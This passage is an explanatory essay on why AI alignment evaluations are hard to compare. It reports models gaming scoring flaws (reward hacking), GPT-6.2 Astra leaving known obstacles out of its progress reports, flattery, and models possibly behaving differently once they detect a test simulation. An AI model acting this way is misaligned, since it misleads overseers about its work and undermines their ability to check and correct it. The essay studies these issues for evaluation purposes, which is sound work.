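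Hitchcock's shopper can check the test for a ripe melon by cutting a few melons open. A person can check for hallucination in a similar way, by looking up the references. An equivalent check for takeover avoidance would involve giving a model a real chance to take control and seeing what it does. Testers have to use simulations instead, and a model that detects a simulation may behave differently in it.

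Results on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. In late 2026 the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent. But in OpenAI's own tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Someone who wants a program that won't cheat on tests and someone who wants honest progress reports need different results, which a single alignment rating doesn't provide.

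Developers can avoid this by reporting a separate verdict for each danger. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it said it was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control from any of them, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in every model except OpenAI's o3. A reader can dispute either verdict without first asking what Anthropic means by "aligned".
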